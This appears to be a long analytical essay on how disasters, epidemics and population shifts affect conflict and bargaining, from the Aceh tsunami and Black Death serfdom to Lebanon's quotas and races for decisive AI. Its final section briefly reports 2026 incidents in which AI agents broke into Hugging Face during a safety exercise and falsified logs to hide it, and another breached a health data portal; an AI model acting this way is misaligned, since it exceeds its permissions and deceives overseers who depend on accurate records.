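Dawn Brancati (2007), in *Political Aftershocks*, examined 185 countries from 1975 to 2002 and found that earthquakes made conflict within countries more likely. The effect was larger for stronger earthquakes in densely populated areas, and for countries that were poor or already had a conflict. Brancati attributed this to competition for scarce supplies.

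In *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict* (2008), Philip Nel and Marjolein Righarts studied many kinds of disaster from 1950 to 2000 and also found that disasters raised the risk of violent civil conflict. The risk was highest in poor and middle-income countries with high inequality, slow growth and governments that were neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. Earthquakes and volcanic eruptions raised it the most.

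In *Don't Blame the Weather!* (2012), Rune Slettebak found the opposite. Countries that had suffered storms, floods, droughts or other climate-related disasters were less likely to have a civil war. Slettebak cited older sociological research, which found that disaster victims usually help one another. In the same year, Drago Bergholt and Päivi Lujala reported that storms and floods reduced economic growth but had no clear effect on the start of armed conflict. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that lost income leads to war, though that evidence was uncertain.

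Part of the disagreement comes from the type of disaster, since Brancati studied only earthquakes while Slettebak left them out. An earthquake strikes without warning and can wreck roads and government offices within a minute. Storms and floods often return to the same places, where people have had more chance to prepare. These differences might explain why earthquakes do more political damage, but none of these studies tested that directly.

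The choice of controls also matters. Large countries have more floods and more civil wars than small ones, so a study that doesn't control for population can find a link between the two even if neither causes the other. Slettebak added disasters to Fearon and David Laitin's established model of civil war, which already controlled for population and income. Disaster counts can also be misleading, because the most widely used database includes an event only if it does enough harm or leads to an emergency appeal. The same storm is more likely to qualify where houses are flimsy and the government is incompetent, and those conditions may themselves lead to war. Brancati partly avoided this problem by measuring the physical strength of earthquakes.

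Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Slettebak asked whether a new civil war began, while Brancati also considered existing conflicts. A disaster could worsen an existing war without starting a new one, or lead to negotiations that later fail. In *From Tremors to Talks* (2012), Joakim Kreutz studied separatist conflicts and found that talks and ceasefires became more likely after disasters. He found weaker evidence for an increase in lasting peace agreements, possibly because they require more trust between opponents than a temporary ceasefire does.

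Recent work has moved away from looking for one average effect. Tobias Ide and colleagues (2020) concluded that climate-related disasters raise the risk of armed conflict mainly in populous, poor countries that exclude some ethnic groups from power. In *Catastrophes, Confrontations, and Constraints* (2023), Ide compared 36 disasters that struck countries already at war. About half had no important effect on the fighting, and the rest split fairly evenly between worsening it and easing it. An average across such cases could easily be close to zero even though some disasters had large effects.

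### Aceh and Sri Lanka after the tsunami

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 struck two regions with separatist wars. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, where about 170,000 people died or went missing, the Free Aceh Movement had been fighting for independence since 1976. The tsunami killed about 35,000 people in Sri Lanka. The Tamil Tigers began fighting for a separate state there in 1983, but a ceasefire had been in place since 2002.

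Aceh's rebels and the Indonesian government signed a peace agreement in August 2005. The rebels gave up their demand for independence and handed over their weapons. In return, Aceh received self-government, the right to have its own political parties and 70% of the revenue from its oil and gas. Monitors from Europe and South-East Asia supervised the disarmament and the withdrawal of troops. At the end of 2006, a former rebel won the election for governor.

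In Sri Lanka, the government and the Tigers agreed in June 2005 to distribute aid jointly, but a nationalist party left the governing coalition in protest, and the Supreme Court suspended the main parts of the plan in July. Mahinda Rajapaksa, who had promised a harder line with the Tigers, won the presidency that November. Full-scale war resumed in 2006 and ended in 2009, when the government destroyed the Tigers.

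The disaster was much worse in Aceh, but severity alone may not explain the difference. Sri Lanka's losses were also enormous, and they fell on Sinhalese, Tamil and Muslim communities alike, so Sri Lanka would have been a promising case if shared suffering were enough.

Negotiations before the 2004 tsunami explain more of the peace in Aceh than the disaster does. Indonesia's vice-president, Jusuf Kalla, was in contact with the rebels during 2004, and shortly before the wave struck, both sides agreed to meet the Finnish mediator Martti Ahtisaari. So the tsunami can't have started the peace process. In *Wave of Peace?* (2008), Jean-Christophe Gaillard, Elsa Clavé and Ilan Kelman concluded that it helped the process along, but that other political factors mattered more.

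In *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012), Kelman reached the same view about disasters in general. Disasters can speed up a reconciliation that already has some other basis, but they rarely create one. Greece and Turkey, for example, became friendlier after each sent rescuers to the other when earthquakes struck both countries in 1999, but their foreign ministers had begun talks before the first earthquake.

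Earlier contacts can't be the whole explanation, because Sri Lanka had them too. Its ceasefire was nearly three years old, though the talks had stalled in 2003. The balance of power also differed. An Indonesian offensive that began in 2003 had badly weakened the Acehnese rebels, who had little prospect of recovering. The Tigers still governed territory and had their own army and navy, but they had lost many fighters when their eastern commander broke away in 2004. Both sides in Sri Lanka could therefore hope to do better by fighting than by accepting the other's terms.

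Aid also had different political effects in Sri Lanka and Aceh. Sharing it with the Tigers would have made them look more like a legitimate government and might have strengthened their control of the north. Their opponents therefore saw sharing aid as a concession that would shift power to the Tigers. In Aceh the rebels did not run a comparable state, and relief work brought thousands of foreigners into a province that Indonesia had largely closed to them. Their presence probably made it harder for either side to resume the war unnoticed.

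In *Rebel Groups as Predatory Organizations* (2009), Kyle Beardsley and Brian McQuinn emphasised how the rebels supported themselves. The Free Aceh Movement depended heavily on people in Aceh, so it had more to lose if it obstructed their recovery. The Tamil Tigers raised much of their money from Tamils abroad, so neglecting local people was less risky for them. On this account, a disaster encourages compromise only if its victims have some power over the leaders who decide between peace and war.

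Two cases can't show which of these differences was decisive, since nearly all of them favoured peace in Aceh. The tsunami may well have brought agreement sooner there, and perhaps it let the rebels drop their demand for independence without seeming to surrender. But in Sri Lanka it gave the two sides another thing to fight over.

### Whom survivors come to trust

Even if leaders don't compromise after a disaster, ordinary people may become more cooperative. Some of the best evidence comes from war. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Michal Bauer and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly 20 survey and experimental studies, which together covered more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more violence tended to join more local groups, take a greater part in community life and behave more generously in experiments. The pattern held for many kinds of violence, often years after the war had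 ended.

This finding is surprisingly consistent, but most of the studies measured cooperation with neighbours. The review found some signs that violence mainly strengthens loyalty to one's own group, and warned that this loyalty does not necessarily promote wider peace. For example, a more united village may also be better at raising a militia.

An earlier experiment by Bauer and colleagues (2014) tested this more directly in Georgia and Sierra Leone. Participants shared rewards with an anonymous partner from their own school or village, or from another one. Those most affected by war between the ages of about 7 and 20 treated members of their own group more equally than their less affected peers did, but they did not treat outsiders more equally. The outsiders were strangers, and wartime enemies would have been a harder test.

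Epidemics may damage trust more than war does, since anyone could be carrying the disease. In *Epidemics and Trust*, Arnstein Aassve and colleagues (2021) studied Americans whose families had emigrated from countries struck by the influenza pandemic of 1918–19. For each additional death per thousand in their family's country of origin, these Americans were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to say that most people can be trusted. Comparisons over such a long period are uncertain, because the countries also differed in how they had experienced the First World War.

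Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2021), in *Covid-19 Crisis and Hostility against Foreigners*, tested whether thinking about a threat shared by the whole world changed how people treated foreigners. They ran an experiment with about 2,200 people in the Czech Republic during a lockdown. Participants could reduce another person's payment without gaining anything themselves. Those whom the researchers had first prompted to think about the pandemic were more hostile to foreigners, including people from other EU countries.

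A government's response to an epidemic can also build trust in that government. Matthias Flückiger, Markus Ludwig and Ali Sina Önder (2019), in *Ebola and State Legitimacy*, found that people in the parts of West Africa most exposed to the 2013–16 Ebola epidemic came to trust their governments more, especially where the authorities had responded strongly. This could help factions that distrust each other, because a trusted government can enforce their agreements. Trust in the government is less useful to them if one of the factions controls it.

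## Population collapse and changing relative numbers in history

An epidemic can also change what each side can demand, because it makes the survivors' labour scarce. The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed about 40% of the population in five years. Lords still had their land, but it brought in little without people to work it.

### Why lords lost in England and won in the east

English labourers soon asked for higher pay. Edward III's government responded with the Ordinance of Labourers in 1349, and Parliament strengthened it with a statute in 1351. These laws required able-bodied people under 60 who had no land or trade of their own to work for the wages customary before the plague, and punished anyone who left a job early. The statute also fixed pay for particular tasks, such as a penny a day for haymaking.

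Courts fined thousands of workers, but each landowner still had a reason to outbid his neighbours for labour. Over the next century real wages roughly doubled, and by 1500 serfdom had almost vanished from England. In much of eastern Europe, by contrast, lords tied peasants to their estates and demanded more unpaid work, a change that historians call the second serfdom.

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, gave an economic reason to expect the eastern outcome. If a family can grow 20 sacks of grain on free land, a landowner has to offer at least 20 sacks to hire them, which leaves him nothing if his soil is no better than theirs. Even if landowners hold all the land, they compete for scarce workers and bid wages up to nearly 20 sacks. They can live off other people's work only if the peasants aren't allowed to leave. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners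 who do no work can exist together, but never all three.

His main example was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow needed a large army and could not pay for it from taxes, so it gave its soldiers estates. Meanwhile, peasants were leaving for newly conquered land along the Volga. The richest landowners could attract peasants with privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement. The soldiers kept losing workers to them and wanted the state to stop peasants from leaving.

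Domar admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" for England after the Black Death. He suspected that English landowners were too divided to bring serfdom back. Landowners who had lost most of their tenants gained if peasants could move, while those who had lost few wanted them to stay. English lords therefore did not bargain as one faction, and neither did Russian lords.

In *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976), the historian Robert Brenner's main objection to explanations based on population was that similar losses had led to opposite results in eastern and western Europe. Scarcity of labour alone therefore could not be the cause. He attributed the difference to the relative strength of lords and peasants. Many western villages had long experience of resisting their lords together over rents and common land, while eastern villages were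 less well organised.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which labor scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. A worker who refuses a job gets a payoff of u from her next-best option. An employer can spend money on guards, courts or pursuit to reduce that payoff by g. Her disagreement point is then u − g, so she will accept worse terms.

The employer pays a wage only if the work succeeds, which happens with a probability a that rises with the worker's effort. Each extra unit of threat lets him cut that wage by one unit, so it saves him a on average. Suppose g units of threat cost him 0.05g². He adds threats until the next unit costs as much as it saves, which happens when 0.1g = a. He chooses a g of 5 if a is 0.5 and a g of 8 if a is 0.8, so employers who want harder work threaten more.

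Coercion in this model always destroys more than it transfers. When a is 0.5 and g is 5, the employer saves 2.5 in wages and spends 1.25 on threats, while the worker is worse off by 5. Part of her loss comes from punishments for failure, which transfer nothing to the employer.

A fall in population raises the price of what a coerced worker produces, which makes her effort more valuable to her employer. It also raises what she could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky showed that coercion increases if the value of her output rises by more than her outside earnings, and decreases if it rises by less.

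| After the plague | Value of her output | Earnings elsewhere | Gap | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many towns need workers | 24 | 16 | 8 | Falls |
| Few towns, strong demand for grain exports | 26 | 9 | 17 | Rises |

The top row resembles western Europe after the Black Death. In eastern Europe, towns were fewer and weaker, and western buyers wanted eastern grain during the later periods of population decline. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offered this as a plausible reading of the history and did not test it. They noted that coercion by one lord helps the others, because workers who run away may only end up on another lord's estate. In a variant of the model, employers must pay for guards before they know whether they will find any workers, and labor scarcity then makes coercion less profitable.

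### Forced labour after the plague in Estonia

The best test comes from Estonia, where German-speaking lords ruled Estonian serfs for centuries. The lords controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways, so serfs had few alternatives. Written contracts recorded how many days each household had to work for its lord. In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) collected thousands of these contracts to see what happened to these obligations after three plagues.

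The plague of 1710–12 was the worst, and the population fell from about 400,000 to 170,000. Some manors lost nobody and others lost every serf, with no clear connection to earlier local conditions. Manors that lost more people then demanded more work for the same amount of land. The average was 27 days of work a week for every six hectares, so a household with three hectares owed about 14 days a week, divided among its members and any hired hands. Losses one standard deviation higher went with about two more days a week for every six hectares.

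These labour dues were in effect the rent for a serf's land. In a free market, rents should have fallen, because land had suddenly become plentiful.

When Raster used recorded deaths to isolate the effect of the plague, the estimate rose to about five days a week, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to ten. The plagues of 1601–6 and 1657 had much smaller effects, around 0.2 and 0.5 days. War accompanied all three plagues, and Russia took the country from Sweden during the last one. These events are less likely to explain the estimates because the study compared manors that went through the same wars under the same rulers.

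In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie found that across 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757, lords extracted more forced labour where there was more land per worker, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Since the data cover a single year, they can't show how lords reacted to a sudden loss of population.

Serfdom already existed in both places, so they provide good evidence that labor scarcity makes existing coercion harsher when workers have nowhere to go. They provide weaker evidence about whether scarcity can turn free people into serfs, which Domar himself thought depended on politics.

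### The persecution of Jews during the Black Death

Even a lord who coerced his peasants needed them alive. The survival of a minority too small to defend itself could depend on whether others needed it.

As the plague spread, Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells and tortured some into confessing. In *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017) studied which cities persecuted their Jewish communities. Of 1,869 cities in western Europe, 363 had a Jewish community in 1347, and records of plague mortality survive for 124 of those. About half of the cities with Jewish communities persecuted them during the plague years.

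The worst-hit cities were less likely to persecute minorities. Jedwab and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. Suffering makes people look for someone to blame, which raises the risk of persecution. But a city that has lost much of its population may also depend more on the services a minority provides, which lowers that risk.

A calculation shows how the second effect could work. Suppose a city could seize property worth 100 from its Jewish residents, whose loans and trade are worth 15 a year to it. At a discount factor δ of 0.8, losing those services forever costs 15/(1 − 0.8) = 75, so a ruthless council would gain by attacking. If the plague kills other lenders and merchants and the services become worth 25 a year, the loss rises to 125, and the council does better to protect the community. If the plague also makes people doubt they have much of a future, and δ falls to 0.7,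 the loss drops to about 83 and the council would again gain by attacking.

Other findings in the study support this account. For a given death rate, persecution was less likely where Jews lent money or provided trade services. High mortality protected them less in towns near the sites of earlier accusations, such as the claim that Jews murdered Christian children. It also protected them less if the plague arrived in January or around Easter, when Christians were inclined to blame Jews for the death of Jesus. Cities that persecuted their Jewish communities grew more slowly in the following centuries.

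To check that mortality was the cause, Jedwab and colleagues used the plague's route. It entered Europe through the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347 and was deadlier in its early months, so a city's links to Messina and its date of infection help predict how many people died. The result held when they used these predictors. The effect also varied with the religious calendar and with what Jews did for a living, which a shortage of people to organise attacks in devastated cities would not explain.

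The sample is still small, and fear of the plague contributed more to some massacres than the plague itself. In Strasbourg, townspeople killed hundreds of Jews in February 1349, months before the disease arrived. The city's leaders had tried to protect the community, which paid them for protection, but the guilds overthrew them a few days before the massacre. The killers then cancelled the debts that people owed to the dead. A minority's usefulness protects it only if the people who benefit are in charge, and people who owe the minority money may not value it as a city treasurer does.

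### Population loss in the Americas

The population of the Americas in 1492 is uncertain, and twentieth-century scholars proposed totals from about 8 million to more than 110 million. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (2019), Alexander Koch and colleagues combined 119 regional estimates to reach a total of about 60 million, with an interquartile range of 45 to 78 million. They estimated that the population fell by roughly 90% over the following century.

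Estimates of the population before the epidemics vary widely because most counts date from afterwards, and researchers have to work backwards. A region with 1 million people in 1600 would have started with 5 million if it had lost 80% of its population, or 20 million if it had lost 95%. Smallpox, measles and other new diseases caused most of the deaths, but war, enslavement, hunger and forced resettlement made the diseases deadlier.

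Populations also collapsed at different times in different places. Matthew Liebmann and colleagues reported in 2016 that the population of the Jemez region of New Mexico fell by more than 80%, but only after 1620, about 80 years after Spaniards first visited. The collapse followed the founding of permanent missions. So first contact did not always destroy a people's ability to bargain.

Labor scarcity did little for the survivors in the Caribbean. Spanish colonists forced them to work, and as they died, Europeans brought in enslaved Africans to replace them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention this as a case that may fit Domar's theory. The survivors' small numbers gave them no leverage because colonists could buy people whom others had already captured, whereas a landowner in England who wanted more workers had to attract them from somewhere else.

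### Accommodation around the Great Lakes

The French were much weaker around the Great Lakes than the Spaniards were in the Caribbean. Historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how the French and the region's Algonquian-speaking peoples dealt with one another from about 1650. Epidemics and Iroquois attacks had driven many of these peoples west as refugees. New France had only about 15,000 colonists in 1700, and most lived far away along the St Lawrence River.

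Neither the French nor the villages could force the other to obey. The French needed furs and military allies against the Iroquois and the British. The villages wanted guns, cloth and metal goods, and a mediator to settle quarrels among them. The two sides worked out customs that belonged fully to neither, often by appealing to what each wrongly believed the other valued.

Murders were hard to settle because French law required the killer's execution, while among Algonquian allies the killer's relatives usually made amends with gifts or a captive. When several men killed two French traders in 1683, the French officer Daniel Greysolon Dulhut had two of the accused shot, one for each victim. A French court would have punished everyone it found guilty, while local custom would not normally have demanded any deaths between allies. Dulhut then gave a feast and presents to ease the grief he had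 caused.

This was a compromise in the sense of the basic model, but it was hardly peaceful. The French and their allies nearly destroyed the Meskwaki people in 1730. Michael McDonnell's *Masters of Empire* (2015) also disputes the picture of shattered refugees, arguing that the Odawa of northern Lake Michigan and Lake Huron remained powerful and made the French adapt to them. If McDonnell is right, the French compromised mainly because they were weaker, which still supports the claim that accommodation depended on their inability to coerce.

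Britain's victory over France removed one of the rivals that the villages had played off against each other. In the early 1760s the British commander Jeffery Amherst cut back the customary gifts. A widespread uprising in 1763 showed that the villages could still harm Britain if it refused to compromise, and it forced Britain to restore much of the old relationship.

American settlers changed that. Their number in Ohio grew from about 45,000 in 1800 to 231,000 in 1810. Unlike fur traders, who depended on native hunters, farmers wanted the land without the people who lived on it. After the War of 1812, Britain stopped supporting native resistance, and the United States could dictate terms. The settlers' numbers mattered a great deal, but the native villages lost their ally and most of their value as trading partners at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

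### When slow change leads to war

The settlers outnumbered the Great Lakes peoples within a generation. Differences in birth rates usually take longer to shift the balance of numbers, which gives the factions more time to adjust. Powell's condition for war depends on how much power changes from one year to the next, and by that test a gain of one percentage point a year seems harmless.

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, argued that a relatively slow shift in power can cause a preventive war if it lasts long enough, and that the war may come only after a delay.

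Powell's reasoning can be extended to show why. Suppose a growing faction has a chance p₀ of winning a war now and pₙ in n years. Even if it hands over all its income until then, and afterwards keeps only what it could win by fighting, its shrinking rival does better to attack now if

(δⁿpₙ − p₀)(1 − d) > d.

With n = 1, this is Powell's condition. For very patient factions, only the total shift matters, however long it takes.

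Suppose the growing faction's chance of winning rises steadily from 30% to 70%, and war destroys 20% of the prize. The table gives the discount factor above which the growing faction's rival attacks immediately. The last column assumes the growing faction must keep at least a quarter of each year's income to live on.

| Length of the shift | Rival attacks if δ is above | If the growing faction must keep a quarter |
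|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 10 years | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| 40 years | 0.994 | 0.988 |

The speed of the shift still matters a lot. A 40-year shift leads to war only if the rival values next year at least 98.8% as much as this year. Few governments value the future that highly, although a religious community worried about its grandchildren might come closer.

An agreement can last for many years before a faction's expected growth ends it, if that growth is still some way off. Suppose everyone knows that the growing faction's odds of winning will stay at 30% for 20 years and then climb to 70% over the following ten. At a δ of 0.98, the shrinking faction has no reason to attack in the first year, because the loss is too distant, but it has one from about year 18.

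### Lebanon's fixed shares

Lebanon is a natural place to look for such a war. It held its last official census in 1932, under French rule. Christians made up slightly more than half of the recorded population, partly because officials counted many emigrants, most of whom were Christian.

In 1943, as Lebanon became independent, leaders of the two most powerful communities made an unwritten agreement known as the National Pact. The president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim, and parliament would have six Christian members for every five Muslim or Druze members. Maronite leaders gave up French protection, and Sunni leaders gave up the idea of union with Syria. By later custom, the speaker of parliament was a Shia Muslim.

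Muslims in Lebanon had higher birth rates than Christians and emigrated less, and the Shia population grew fastest. By 1975 Muslims and Druze almost certainly outnumbered Christians, although nobody could prove it without a census. Muslim politicians wanted a larger share of power, while many Christian leaders feared that one concession would lead to another. The civil war that began in April 1975 lasted until 1990 and killed perhaps 150,000 people. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped to end it, divided the seats in parliament equally between Christians and Muslims and moved much of the president's authority to the cabinet.

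Some of this matches Krainin's argument. The balance changed over decades, the pact held for a long time before breaking down, and Maronite militias were arming while they were still strong.

But the 6:5 ratio does not seem to have been the main obstacle to peace. In February 1976 the Maronite president, Suleiman Frangieh, backed a Syrian plan for equal numbers of Christian and Muslim seats. Kamal Jumblatt, the Druze leader of a left-wing alliance, rejected it. He wanted to abolish religious quotas, and his side was winning. Syria then sent in its army to stop him, and the war went on for 14 more years before the parties accepted much the same division of seats.

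In *The Breakdown of the State in Lebanon, 1967–1976* (2000), Farid el-Khazen put more weight on Palestinian armed groups. After Jordan expelled them in 1970–71, Lebanon became their main base for attacks on Israel, and Israel struck back on Lebanese territory. Many Muslims supported the Palestinians, while many Christians saw them as an army for the Muslim side. The government could not restrain them without risking a split in its army. Michael Hudson had warned in *The Precarious Republic* (1968) that Lebanon's institutions were too rigid to cope with rapid social change.

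The timing favours el-Khazen's explanation. Birth rates had been changing the balance for decades, and a crisis in 1958 had ended within months, whereas the Palestinian forces had arrived only a few years before the war. The war therefore looks more like the result of a sudden power shift than a slow one. The sides also didn't stay divided by religion, since by the end of the war rival Shia movements were fighting each other, as were rival Christian forces. Still, Hudson's point helps explain why the new danger was so hard to contain, because any response meant reopening a bargain that had no procedure for revision.

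### What a quota can absorb

A group's numbers give it power when it can organise, arm itself or withhold something that others need. Estonian serfs became more valuable to their lords after the plague but could not take their labour elsewhere. Lebanon's Shia were about a fifth of the population in 1932 but had little influence, because most were poor villagers represented by a few landowning families. They later gained power through mass movements and then through Hezbollah, the armed party that Iran helped create in the 1980s.

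A fixed quota can survive some change in relative numbers. Suppose factions are disputing shares of government, and war would destroy 20% of what is at stake. The National Pact gave Muslims and Druze 5/11 of the seats, or 45.5%. A faction with that share that would win a war with probability p can expect 0.8p from fighting, so it prefers the quota as long as p is below about 57%. An equal split raises that limit to 62.5%. If war destroyed only 10%, the limits would fall to about 51% and 56%, so an outdated quota lasts longer when war would be more destructive.

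Within those limits, a quota means the factions don't have to renegotiate after every change in birth rates. It also reassures a shrinking group that it will not lose seats each year, which removes much of its reason to fight early. Reallocating seats automatically after each census would keep each group's share of seats closer to its share of the population, but it would remove this reassurance and make every census a political battle.

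A fixed quota offers reassurance only to the extent that the growing side has reasons to honour it, and the quota can stay the same after the balance of power has changed. Lebanon's equal split of parliamentary seats between Christians and Muslims did not stop Hezbollah from keeping its weapons after the civil war. In May 2008 its fighters seized much of west Beirut within days, and the settlement that followed gave its alliance enough cabinet posts to block major decisions, while the religious shares in parliament did not change.

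## Disasters, war and races for decisive technology

Hezbollah's weapons changed the balance of power in Lebanon faster than birth rates had. A new technology could change the balance between states even faster, and a powerful enough one could permanently decide which state prevails. Tomasik's main worry about disasters short of extinction is that they would make countries race for such a technology.

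In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he argued that disasters make war more likely by disrupting societies, and that war would drive countries into a reckless race for AGI. They would build whatever system they could get working first, instead of taking longer to build one that served many values. He guessed that this could make the future 10% to 1,000% worse than a slow, cooperative project would.

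A chain like this can have a small total effect even if each event makes the next more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster raises the chance of war between great powers by 10 percentage points, such a war raises the chance of a reckless race by 30 points, and a reckless race raises the chance that the winner ignores everyone else's values by 40 points. Through this chain, the disaster makes that outcome more likely by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 1.2 percentage points. That increase could still matter a great deal if the winner controls the whole future.

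### From disaster to war between great powers

Tomasik offers little direct evidence that disasters lead to the kind of war he fears. He cites a 2008 survey in which the median estimate was a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a million people before 2100, and says that such disasters seem likely to raise the risk of war. Covid-19 has since killed many millions of people and soured relations between the United States and China, but it did not lead to a war between them.

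Studies disagree about whether disasters make civil war more likely, and the clearest evidence that they do comes from poor, divided countries. A civil war in such a country would not start a race for AGI. To start one, a disaster would have to set the few states that could build AGI against each other. This could happen, for example, if the disaster crippled one of them for only a few years and the others expected it to recover.

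### What wars did for nuclear weapons

There is better evidence that war speeds up the development of dangerous technology. Tomasik points out that international conflict motivated every major nuclear programme. In wartime, governments spend heavily, accept more risk and find it harder to cooperate with their rivals.

A race for decisive technology can start from a mistaken suspicion and continue after the suspicion is gone, as the Manhattan Project did. The project built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 money. The scientists who pressed for it feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany never came close. American investigators in Europe had found this out by late 1944, and the project continued anyway.

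Other programmes had weaker or slower links to war. India lost a border war to China in 1962 but did not test a nuclear device until 1974, ten years after China's first test. Israel began building its reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s, after two wars with its neighbours. In both cases, fear of future wars probably mattered as much as past wars.

Pakistan comes closest to the full sequence of disaster, war and a race for decisive technology. In November 1970 a cyclone killed perhaps 300,000 people or more in East Pakistan. Anger at the government's slow response helped a party that wanted autonomy for the East win the national election a month later. The military government refused to hand over power, civil war followed, and in December 1971 India intervened and defeated Pakistan's army. East Pakistan became Bangladesh, and within weeks Pakistan's new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started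 a nuclear weapons programme. But the East had wanted autonomy long before the cyclone, and the party might have won the election even if the cyclone had not happened.

Tomasik's list also leaves out wars that produced no bomb. Dozens of countries have fought wars since 1945, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. South Korea began a secret programme in the 1970s, two decades after the Korean War, and stopped under American pressure. Sweden worked towards a bomb while neutral and at peace, then gave up. War makes a race more likely, but rivalry can also start one in peacetime, and alliances and outside pressure can end it.

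### Countries that turned back

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had lost much of their purpose. The white minority government may also have been unwilling to leave them to its successors. Argentina and Brazil, which had run rival nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities.

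In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine may have had little to bargain with, because Russia had always held the launch codes, but other states can still see that it disarmed in return for assurances and was later invaded.

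A frightening crisis can also lead rivals to cooperate. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw them. In June 1963 they set up a direct line between their capitals, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

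The crisis probably helped, but talks on a test ban had begun in 1958. The treaty was also easy to check, because other countries could detect tests in the atmosphere from far away. It did not ban underground tests or end the arms race. The Soviet Union had a few dozen long-range missiles in 1962 and more than a thousand by 1970, and the two sides did not agree to limit such missiles until 1972.

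### When there is no later round

The United States and the Soviet Union could keep agreements partly because each would still be there to respond if the other cheated. A technology that let one side win permanently would remove the threat of a response.

Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which each faction gets 3 a year if both keep an agreement and 1 if both cheat, and a lone cheat gets 5. Now let q be the chance that cheating wins the contest for good. A successful cheat gets 5 in every later year. If the attempt fails, the other side retaliates and the cheat gets 1. The agreement lasts only if

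δ ≥ 1/(2 − 2q).

| Chance that cheating wins for good | Lowest δ at which the agreement lasts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | None |

When the chance is 50% or more, no amount of patience deters cheating, because the future benefits that used to deter it are now what a successful cheater wins. Both factions would still gain from a deal. If both race with even odds, and the winner gets 5 a year and the loser nothing, each can expect only 2.5 a year, compared with 3 under a deal.

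The competitors therefore have to agree on a deal before anyone wins. Afterwards the loser has nothing to bargain with, and the winner will share only if its own values favour sharing or if it has already built the compromise into the technology. Racing makes it harder to build in a compromise, because designing a system that serves rival values takes time that a competitor may think it can't spare.

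Verification matters more when nobody can punish cheating afterwards. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013) describes the physicist Leo Szilard's idea that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, because they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it is not preparing a surprise attack. Similarly, a country that had really stopped training powerful AI systems might gain by letting a rival's inspectors into its data centres.

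But a technology can look decisive without being so. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Tomasik assumed that whoever built AGI first could do so. If he is wrong, and several states or companies reach it at about the same time, the threat of retaliation would still restrain them.

### Companies in the lead

Tomasik expected governments to build AGI, or at least to control whoever did, because he thought the military would not let such a threat to national security develop unchecked. In late 2026, companies lead the work and the government negotiates with them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies in August to try to settle how it would regulate the most advanced models.

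He was partly right. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to review such models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The government also decides which chips American companies may sell to China. Tomasik also warned that fierce competition between companies could be dangerous.

Today's race began without a disaster or a war, so preventing disasters would not have prevented it. A war could still make it worse by bringing in military funding and ending talks between rival states. It could also lead a government to merge its country's competing projects, which would reduce competition within the country but intensify it between countries.

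Part of the commitment problem is easier to solve when the competitors are companies rather than countries. A government can pass laws that bind all the companies in its territory, so that none of them has to trust the others to slow down, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China.

### What followed the AI incidents of 2026

In July, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents ran on OpenAI's models and that Australia later said another OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents are more like the Cuban missile crisis than a plague or a war, because they are scares that might lead rivals to cooperate before a catastrophe happens.

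In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on leading companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also wanted to let safety measures catch up, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, played down the danger. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes this split and the agreement that came out of a White House meeting on 29 September.

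President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. They did not promise to slow down, and Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" the technology.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). It also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). At a later meeting, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These deadlines will at least make it easier to see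 which companies comply.

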